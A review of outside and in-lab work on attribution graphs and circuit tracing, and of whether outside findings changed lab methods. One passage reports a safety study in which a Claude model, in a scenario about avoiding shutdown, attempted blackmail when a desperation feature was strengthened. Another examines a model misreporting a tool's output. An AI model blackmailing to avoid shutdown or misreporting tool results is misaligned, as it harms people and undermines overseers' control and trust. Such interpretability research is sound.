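A year later, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia could make graphs with both kinds of replacement for Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting an attention node shows the query and key features, singly and in pairs, that made it attend where it did. In August 2025, the joint report had said that nobody had reproduced attention tracing on an open model. Anyone can now try it on a small one, though the announcement includes an example graph but no measurement of how faithful such graphs are.

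*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further until it uses fewer attention connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the retrained GPT-2 needed five heads to do what took more than forty in the original. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, these graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work the way the original does.

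### EleutherAI and Goodfire rebuild the method

Two groups wrote their own graph code. EleutherAI's Attribute library supports cross-layer transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it as independent of Anthropic's release. Goodfire used its version to check the method against a mechanism that researchers already partly understood.

For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers wrote their own code to build and prune graphs, and took only the display from Anthropic. Their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small averaged 79 active features per token and reached 59% token accuracy, similar to Anthropic's. They then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. To see which ending years each feature promotes, they varied the starting year across about 100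 prompts.

The graph identified relevant features without the laborious experiments that Hanna and two colleagues had needed in 2023. But the features looked different from the neurons in that study, which suppress years before the starting year and promote those after it. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. One that ranked 14th of 137 worked against the task by favouring small numbers. An unexpected feature favoured even years after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", which suggests that it represents opposites in general.

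Goodfire therefore replicated the method more than the mechanism. The narrow features resemble the lookup table features for addition, and may be another case of a transcoder breaking up a smoother structure. The researchers selected features from a single prompt and looked at each one's contribution separately. They ran no interventions, so they couldn't tell whether the features or the neurons better describe what GPT-2 does.

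### Images and text in Gemma 3

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Jingcheng Yang, Tianhu Xiong and colleagues, mostly at the University of Illinois, extended circuit-tracer to images. They traced Gemma 3 4B, which turns an image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. Image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, but text tokens only to earlier ones, so the researchers had to adapt the graphs.

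The researchers trained per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on 360,000 examples, 60% of which included an image. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100s. Computing a graph took 20 minutes on one H100, but interpreting it took far more compute, because finding the text and images that activate about 1,000 features took 20 H100-hours. Some features became clear only after the researchers added related images, such as 30 more pictures of sea otters.

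To test a circuit, they gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated the features from a graph for Earth, the output changed to Earth. They also found that features combining visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. In a third case, the model miscounted the fingers on a six-fingered hand. The graph suggests that features for hands strongly activate "five" and outweigh the visual evidence for "six".

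These explanations are plausible but lightly tested. The circuits were assembled by hand, and the researchers judged the interventions by inspection, without success rates. They also ran the interventions in the model with transcoders in place, which is a weaker check on the original model's mechanism.

### Image generation, with a comparison against simpler methods

*DifFRACT*, by Artyom Mazur, Nina Konovalova and Aibek Alanov, has stronger tests. It uses its own code to trace diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The researchers ran FLUX.1 [schnell] with four steps. In the blocks they traced, text and image have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention. The inputs to each MLP change a lot from step to step, so each transcoder also receives the step number. Without it, the text transcoders made twice the error or needed several times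 as many active features. Each graph explains one feature at one position and step, not a whole image.

As a check, the researchers made graphs for 20 image features at all four steps. The text's share of the influence fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, which matches earlier work showing that diffusion models rely on the prompt mostly at the start. Interventions showed the same pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

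A more useful experiment dealt with colour. When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, the model often paints it red. In the graph for a "red" image feature, text features on "stop sign" pushed it up and features for "white" pushed it down. The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three associated text features from the graph. Suppressing four features could work better than suppressing one whatever the choice, so they also tried other ways of picking the three. They generated 30 images for each of eight prompts, and an annotator judged them without knowing which method had produced them:

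| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus three that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features got the colour right 5.4 points more often than those chosen by co-activation, which isn't a statistically significant difference, but they destroyed fewer objects. Of the roughly 33 images in which the graph's features destroyed the object, 30 came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". They rarely destroyed the object on the other seven prompts.

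The gap was wider in two other image models. Where the unmodified model had produced the usual colour, features chosen from the graph corrected 81.9% of images in FLUX.1 [dev], compared with 62.7% for features chosen by co-activation. In SD3.5-medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. A vision-language model judged the images in both cases. Most circuit-tracing case studies don't compare the graph with a way of choosing features that takes less compute, so they can't show what the graph adds.

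Graphs can also reveal features that inhibit a concept. The graph for "cat" had negative edges from a feature that is active on the word "dog". Suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 1 of 36 images. Suppressing them less strongly while also inverting the inhibiting feature produced a cat in 13 of 36. Because the suppression strength also changed, this comparison only partly isolates the inhibiting feature's role.

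The researchers looked through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their case studies, so the case studies aren't typical results. When the target was an image feature, errors accounted for 30% of its input and features for only 46%. This work also keeps attention frozen.

### Whether languages share features

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own transcoders and computed the graphs with circuit-tracer. Earlier studies disagreed about whether multilingual models process other languages through English or use features that all their languages share. To find out which, Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They also trained one model without any English.

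They measured how multilingual a feature is by counting the passages in each language on which it is active. If $p_l$ is the share in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern held for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need English to develop shared features. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern an architectural property, but their results don't support such a broad claim, because the pattern was absent from their four-layer models and the largest model they checked was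 Llama 3.2 1B.

The graphs also show how the model returns to a particular language. A small set of often-active features in the last layers receives information about the language from early features and from the words themselves. By changing these features, the researchers could suppress one output language and substitute another. This fits the Spanish example from the circuit-tracer paper, but goes further by substituting a chosen language.

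The graphs also suggest why the models did worse in Arabic. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, and layers up to the third mostly reassembled them. The study didn't depend on Anthropic's models or transcoders. Training a model without English tested an explanation that prompts alone couldn't have ruled out.

### Spotting errors in a chain of thought

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether a graph looks different when the model makes a mistake. They work at Meta, and Zhao is also at the University of Edinburgh. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used circuit-tracer to compute a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They then reduced each graph to summary statistics, such as the number of active features, how strong and influential they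 were, and how densely the nodes were connected, and trained a classifier on these to predict whether the step was wrong.

They compared it with methods based on the model's output probabilities or internal activations. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors.

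| Task | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best alternative | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% | 63% |
| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% | 86% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but too little for a practical detector. Only 0.2% of steps on the logic task were wrong, so a threshold that catches 95% of errors would produce 190 correct warnings and about 79,000 false ones per 100,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation for routine use.

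The signal also depends on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions reached only 57.0% on school maths problems, and one trained on those problems reached 45.8% on logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy. It's unclear how much the graph's structure matters. Removing the measures of how nodes connect lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing the statistics on feature activity and influence, of which only influence has to come from a graph, lowered it to 88.3%.

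The researchers used a graph to correct a mistake. While evaluating 7×((5+9)+7), the model correctly added 5+9 to get 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. A multiplication feature in the last layer was unusually active. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. Two examples are too few to estimate a success rate. A last-layer feature also acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing this one may have blocked the wrong output without repairing the reasoning behind it.

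Graphs can also explain the score of a linear probe, a direction in the residual stream that researchers have trained to detect a concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) starts the trace from the probe's direction instead of the vector that scores an output token, and otherwise builds the graph in the same way. This could help with concepts that the model represents but doesn't put into words.

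### Automating the reading

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph by hand. Their method gets a graph from Neuronpedia and has a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then group the features by where they are active in these prompts.

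For example, one feature was active on "is" at the end of the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it could have been a feature for the word "is". In the other prompts, it was active on "is", "as" and "the", mostly just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital". A researcher can check the rule that produced a label, which would be harder if a language model had assigned the label directly.

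The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the method put 458 of them into eight groups. The resulting diagram had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made diagram on Neuronpedia had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, but it used only 21 features. The higher scores therefore don't show that the automatic groups are better.

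The interventions are a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one fact and amplified those for another, in the same way that Hanna and colleagues turned Austin into Sacramento. They ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B, leaving attention free to respond. One control used random features from the same layers, and another used the most influential features regardless of their labels. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer:

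| Type of fact | Labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The absolute rates are generous because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each swap, kept the best, and counted a swap as successful if the first piece of the intended answer appeared anywhere in the continuation. But they ran a similar search over strengths for the controls, and allowed the same choice of combinations for the random features. The large difference from the controls is therefore strong evidence that the groups capture something the model uses, at least for state capitals and authors.

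The researchers redirected the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states using automatic labels for the Dallas features, and for 38 using human labels. This effective tie suggests that automatic grouping can replace manual work for simple facts, but all four tasks have the same two-step structure, and the method was much less successful with painters.

Researchers are further from merging graphs from many prompts into a general algorithm, and the closest attempts compare graphs without merging them. Zhao and colleagues reduce each graph to statistics. Circuit-Motifs, a tool by the physical scientist Michael J. Kenney, uses a technique from systems biology to look for small patterns of connections that recur in graphs.

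### Who the extenders were

| Work | Code for the graphs | Where the researchers work |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Anthropic |
| Goodfire | Own code, Anthropic's display | Company |
| Attribute | Own code | EleutherAI, a non-profit |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | circuit-tracer, extended | University of Illinois, one independent researcher |
| *DifFRACT* | Own code | HSE University, MBZUAI, FusionBrain Lab |
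| Harrasse and colleagues | circuit-tracer | Max Planck, University of Toronto, the company Martian and others |
| Zhao and colleagues | circuit-tracer | Meta, University of Edinburgh |
| Birardi and Paulo | Neuronpedia | The company Orma Lab, EleutherAI |

Universities and companies outside Anthropic did most of the applied work, but some of their researchers had ties to the original teams. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI co-wrote part of the joint report. Florent Draye, who co-led the multilingual study, also worked on CLT-Forge, for which Draye and colleagues had German public funding. *DifFRACT* is probably the most independent of the detailed studies, because its researchers wrote their own code and trained their own transcoders for a kind of model that Anthropic's papers hadn't covered.

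Researchers also contributed some of their extensions to the shared tools. Zheng Zhao, for example, helped make circuit-tracer work with Meta's transcoders. The largest language model in these outside studies has 8 billion parameters.

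## Whether outside findings changed work inside the labs

Researchers outside Anthropic have used attribution graphs to correct image colours, compare languages and flag mistakes in arithmetic. It's harder to establish whether any of this changed what the labs do, because labs publish only part of their work and seldom explain why they changed a method. Four kinds of uptake are worth separating, from weakest to strongest:

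- Citation: the lab mentions an outside result in a publication.
- Test: the lab tries the result on its own models or data, or helps someone else try it.
- Change of method: the lab does something differently because of the result.
- Deployed use: the lab applies the changed method to a model that the public can use, in order to check or improve that model.

"Outside" researchers here are those who had neither a job nor a fellowship at the lab when they did the work, so Google DeepMind's researchers are outsiders to Anthropic. A change of method counts only if there is some sign that the outside result prompted it, because groups can reach the same idea separately, as several did with transcoders.

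The 2024 transcoder papers arguably changed work inside Anthropic, since the company built its method on the same logic and later used a version of it on Claude Opus 4.6. It is unclear whether findings published after March 2025, when other groups began to replicate and extend the method, also changed work inside the labs.

### The joint report as an exchange

When Anthropic released the library in May 2025, it said that it hoped for extensions that would improve the tools themselves. The joint report came out about ten weeks later and is the best-documented exchange so far. Lindsey and colleagues list separate authors for each part:

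| Part | Authors | Anthropic staff and Fellows among them |
|---|---|---|
| Where circuit tracing fits in | Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath | Lindsey |
| Replications and limitations | Hanna, Lewis, Ameisen | Ameisen, Hanna (Fellow) |
| Transcoder designs and training | Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges, Merullo, Paulo | Piotrowski (Fellow) |
| Open questions | Nanda, Lindsey | Lindsey |

People from Anthropic and elsewhere worked on every part, but no permanent Anthropic employee co-wrote the part with most of the new experiments. According to Lin, four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Outside groups therefore did much of the work for a comparison that Anthropic might otherwise have had to run itself. They also supplied EleutherAI's training code, Goodfire's replication and the website that hosts the graphs.

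Lin writes that Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. This probably made the replications more reliable but less independent than if each group had worked only from the published papers.

On the scale above, the joint report counts as a test. Anthropic researchers co-authored the report, which includes outside experiments that an Anthropic Fellow helped run. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic then changed anything, partly because so many of the results were negative. Skip connections brought no clear improvement in GPT-2, and end-to-end training slightly lowered the replacement score. These results gave Anthropic little reason to change its methods, so if it carried on as before, that wouldn't show whether it had taken them seriously.

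The advice to train with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, and then prune, is different because following it could change a lab's settings. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic followed it without knowing how sparse its newer replacement models are before and after pruning.

The joint report raises many open questions, and Anthropic has since worked on at least two of them. In October 2025 it studied how to capture geometric structure that separate features break up. A note from May 2026 partly addresses how to describe a circuit without tying the description to a single prompt. Outside researchers took up other questions, such as how to automate the reading of graphs and what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

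This overlap is weak evidence of outside influence, because Ameisen and Lindsey helped write the questions. Anthropic may have continued work that its own researchers already wanted to do.

### Counting characters on a curve

Work on geometric structure is the closest Anthropic's research comes to a traceable case of outside influence. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen wrote the joint report's warning that transcoders can "shatter" such structure, including the number helix that outside researchers had found. Eleven weeks later, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) worked through a similar problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

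The researchers asked how Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Haiku receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In their main example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. Adding "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line.

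The attribution graph showed these steps as features. Features for the position in the line and for the line width activate features for the distance from the limit. These distance features combine with features for the planned next word to activate features that predict a new line. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and interventions without the graph, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

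The features were only part of the explanation. Ten of them cover the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of the variation in six dimensions. Some attention heads rotate this curve so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the limit is near. Changing the count in only those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

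Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a list of features can be true but needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax". This develops the joint report's warning and also softens it. Anthropic's dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features split according to line width. Recent work had raised the concern that larger dictionaries would cut such a curve into ever more pieces.

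The study clearly qualifies as a test, because it discusses earlier work on number helices and finds a similar shape in a new task. The task also came from outside work, in which Eric Michaud and colleagues had identified line-breaking as one of about 400 clusters of skills in a very small Pythia model. The acknowledgements thank McGrath and Lewis, who co-wrote the joint report, for comments on the draft.

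The evidence for a change of method is weaker. The researchers found the curves by hand and describe the result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe". They call for methods that would find such shapes automatically, similar to those called for in the joint report. Ameisen co-wrote both the warning and the study, and a project of this size was probably under way before the joint report came out. Outside research on how models represent numbers very likely influenced the work, but there is no good evidence that the joint report did.

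Gurnee and colleagues also shared graphs of the same task in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B through Neuronpedia. So Anthropic's researchers did use the open tools, but to give readers something to explore rather than to establish their findings about Claude.

### Outside credit for a training method

Anthropic credits outside researchers more explicitly in its October 2025 update, which is about training dictionaries, the general name for autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders. Training normally begins with random weights. Anthropic instead started each feature's encoder from a real activation vector $x$, mixed with a random vector $r$:

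$$w = s\,(x - \mu) + (1 - s)\,r$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the chosen activation vectors, and $s$ sets how much of the starting point comes from data. With $s = 0$, the starting point is fully random. Using data is meant to start features in directions the model uses, so training has less to correct.

The researchers tried this on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training. In their largest sparse autoencoder, it reduced the number of active features by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%. It helped much less with weakly causal crosscoders, whose features read from one layer and help reconstruct that layer and later ones. In those, the number of active features fell by about 1% and the error by 2.3%.

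The update cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose for the finding that the starting point affects which features an autoencoder learns. Gonçalo Paulo, of EleutherAI, also co-wrote the joint report's part on transcoders. Ten days after publishing the update, Anthropic added a note crediting an earlier post by Peigné that had proposed starting from data points. Lee Sharkey had pointed out the post to the team.

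Peigné's post can't have prompted Anthropic's experiments, because Anthropic heard about it only after running them. Paulo and Belrose's finding may have prompted them, but Anthropic cites it as background and doesn't say that it was the reason. It is therefore safest to say that Anthropic cited outside work and tested an idea that someone outside had already published, not that outside work changed its method.

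The case also shows how a lab's use of outside work could go unrecorded. Four months later, Anthropic used weakly causal crosscoders to trace a computation in Claude Opus 4.6. If it trained them with the new initialisation, it used work that builds on an outside finding to study a deployed model. Readers can't tell, because the description of those crosscoders doesn't cover how their weights were initialised.

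### Whether Anthropic still uses cross-layer transcoders

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the feed from Anthropic's interpretability site, lists 14 posts from August 2025 to early July 2026. Only one, on a toy model of faithfulness, mentions transcoders in its title or summary. Several later posts are about other tools. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both use a language model to describe internal activations in words, and HeadVis displays what attention heads do.

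Anthropic was still using cross-layer transcoders in May 2026, and its update that month uses their features throughout. The update deals with features that look alike but have different effects. On a question about the colour of grass, two features both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature was connected to later features for colour codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

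The researchers found this by ranking each feature's connections to later features, adjusting the fixed weight between two features for how they are active together on real text. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues had compared fixed weights with typical contributions and found that the two could give quite different rankings. That similarity isn't evidence that their paper prompted the new work.

To measure whether the connections help, the researchers made ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5:

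| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the best score ranks the right feature at about position 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The improvement is modest and comes from only ten groups. Still, it matters for anyone who labels features from passages alone, because the labels here were hardly better than chance at predicting effects.

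Anthropic has also used this kind of analysis in safety work. It studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. It was also the only one that made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. Anthropic says the analysis helps it decide which features to monitor.

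These uses don't answer the main outside criticism of cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how these transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts. Anthropic's update ranks connections without discussing this risk, although its interventions do test whether individual features have the predicted effect. Joshua Batson of Anthropic had commented on a draft of the criticism, so at least one person at the company knew of it, but that is weaker evidence of influence than a citation would be.

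Anthropic therefore seems to use at least two kinds of replacement. The line-break study used a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features, as did parts of the company's work on attention. The most likely reason for the change came from inside Anthropic. Kamath and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that an edge should cross only one attention layer so that researchers can find the heads behind it. The change also doesn't clearly avoid the shortcut problem, because these crosscoders still let features write to later layers.

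### An attribution graph in a system card

Anthropic published a *System Card* (February 2026) with Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's abilities and safety tests. The card includes the clearest case of circuit tracing on a model released to the public.

In automated tests, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output when that output was wrong or surprising. In one episode, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, which suggested that the model might be deceiving the user on purpose.

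The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. Two mechanisms competed. One attended to the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. The other attended to the user's question, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool, and where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The second mechanism determined the answer, so the model copied its own earlier result. The graph showed no sign of an intention to deceive.

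Features for deception and false information activated just after the model wrote 491, and an activation oracle also described the response as deceptive at that point. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies asking whether the output was really 491. Anthropic concludes that the model inserted the number because of its earlier calculation, then recognised that this was misleading.

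The graph was useful here because it separated two explanations that would have produced the same sentence. This required tracing attention, which the March 2025 method couldn't do. But the published evidence is thin. The card shows a simplified diagram of one episode and reports neither a replacement score for the graph nor an intervention, such as suppressing the feature for 91 at the user's question to see whether the model would then report 492. By the checks described earlier, the explanation is a plausible hypothesis that other methods partly support.

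Anthropic credits the graph only to its own papers, one on circuit tracing and one on tracing attention. Elsewhere in the same card, it credits several outside groups. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, each have a section with their own summary of their tests, and Andon Labs has one on its simulated business. The card's format therefore doesn't fully explain why the graph has no outside credit, although crediting a company that tested the model is different from tracing where every idea came from.

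Outside researchers had published earlier versions of some of the ideas. Ge and colleagues at Fudan broke attention scores into pairs of features in 2024, a year before Anthropic's paper on the subject. As with the transcoder papers, an idea published outside reached a deployed model through Anthropic's own research. No outside finding published after March 2025 can be traced into the card as clearly.

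It's also unclear how much the graph mattered to the release. Anthropic describes its use of graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles as an experiment with practical tools. It says that none of the increases it found in misaligned behaviour affected its deployment assessment, and doesn't say that the graph led to a change in training. In later cards, for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic describes searching training transcripts for active features linked to concepts such as deception. This method can cover far more text than drawing graphs by hand, but doesn't show how the features affect one another.

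Anthropic used its other published graphs of Claude for research rather than release decisions. In an August 2025 note, for example, Anthropic examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku says it doesn't know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student, although it can otherwise answer. The graph linked "preschool student" to features for young children, then to role-playing as a child, and finally to "I don't know". Strengthening one of the child features made the model give its age as five. The note doesn't draw on the open tools or on any outside extension of the method.

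### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

Google DeepMind is the best example of a lab changing its methods after outside work. It adopted EleutherAI's skip connections in Gemma Scope 2 and recommends them for making graphs. It also trained some cross-layer transcoders, a design from Anthropic.

DeepMind evidently did its own testing, because it viewed skip connections more favourably than the joint report did, even though Neel Nanda of DeepMind co-wrote that report. Gemma 3 is a public model, but DeepMind released the transcoders for it as a resource for researchers. The case shows that DeepMind changed its method, but not that it used graphs to decide whether a model was safe to release.

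OpenAI has published work on a different approach, the weight-sparse transformer, a model trained so that most of its connections are zero. The aim is to make the model's own units readable, which would make a transcoder unnecessary. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia had worked with OpenAI on a display for one such model. The joint report had listed this approach among its open questions and cited an earlier example by other researchers. OpenAI was using the same website as the circuit tracers, but this project shows no sign that it had taken up their findings. Lin and colleagues warn that the work isn't yet fully validated.

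Meta's researchers went further with the released tools than OpenAI's did. Zhao and colleagues used circuit-tracer, which was built outside Meta, to look for reasoning errors in a model Meta had released. They also helped make the library work with their transcoders, which improved it for other users. The method didn't become a routine check on Meta's models, and the researchers considered that it required too much computation for that.

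### People who worked on both sides

Citations are a poor guide to influence when the same people work both inside and outside the labs, as the Anthropic Fellows who wrote circuit-tracer did. In their paper on the library, Hanna and colleagues list Piotrowski's affiliation as Anthropic, but according to a footnote, both Fellows did the work as part of the programme. The affiliation may therefore reflect the fellowship rather than a permanent job.

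The main contributors continued to publish on open models. Hanna was still updating the library in April 2026, when he also published the planning study with Ameisen. Piotrowski worked with Stepan Shabalin on the 2026 comparison that found a poor match between transcoders and the MLPs they imitate. Lin had listed Shabalin and Paulo as EleutherAI researchers in June 2025, and Paulo later co-wrote the work on grouping features automatically. These publications don't show who advised a lab, applied for a job there or discussed results with a former mentor.

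Ameisen is the clearest link. He helped write the paper on the original method, the library paper, the joint report's account of limitations, the attention paper, the line-break study and the planning study. His involvement makes it more likely that outside work had some influence, but also harder to detect, because if a result on an open model changed his mind about how to trace Claude, he wouldn't have needed to cite it. It is also less clear who counts as "outside", since the people best placed to pass on a finding were often Fellows or their collaborators.

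The Fellows programme has continued to bring work on open models into Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic described a Fellows project on a problem its own staff had faced. A sparse autoencoder produces a separate list of features for every token, which can mean millions of activations per transcript. For the Opus 4.6 card, the staff had narrowed these down using pairs of contrasting prompts. The project instead averaged the model's activations over each conversation turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages.

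The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones. Anthropic says it is excited to use such techniques in auditing, but this statement doesn't report using them on Claude. The project also started from a problem inside the lab and used an open model to test a solution, so it isn't an example of an independent finding changing the lab's plans.

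Tools have also mostly spread from the labs to outside researchers. Anthropic published HeadVis at the start of May 2026, and by 9 June Neuronpedia offered it for 37 models. Natural language autoencoders spread in a similar way that month. Neuronpedia makes it easier for outsiders to adopt Anthropic's methods, but it reveals much less about what Anthropic learns from outsiders.

### Small open models and private transcoders

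The outside findings, whatever their quality, may also have been less useful to the labs because they came from small models, whose mechanisms Lindsey and colleagues often found less exciting than Haiku's. A circuit for state capitals in Gemma is little help to Anthropic in understanding how a much larger model handles a long programming task. Findings about the method should carry over better, because a transcoder that takes shortcuts in a small model may well do so in a large one, though someone would still have to check.

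Only the labs can do that checking for their private models. For example, per-layer and cross-layer transcoder graphs of Gemma 2 2B disagreed on the text of the MIT software licence. Anthropic could test a Claude model by training both kinds of transcoder, tracing the same passage and suppressing the features on which the graphs disagree. Outsiders can't, because Anthropic has released neither Claude's weights nor its transcoders. If Anthropic has run such a test, the result could have changed its practice without leaving a public record.

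Anthropic doesn't discuss circuit-tracer or skip transcoders in its monthly updates from August and October 2025 or from May and June 2026. This is only weak evidence that it ignored them, because the updates are short and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Outside advice is most likely to affect details such as a dictionary's sparsity or how its training starts, and these are also the easiest details to leave out of a note about what a model does.
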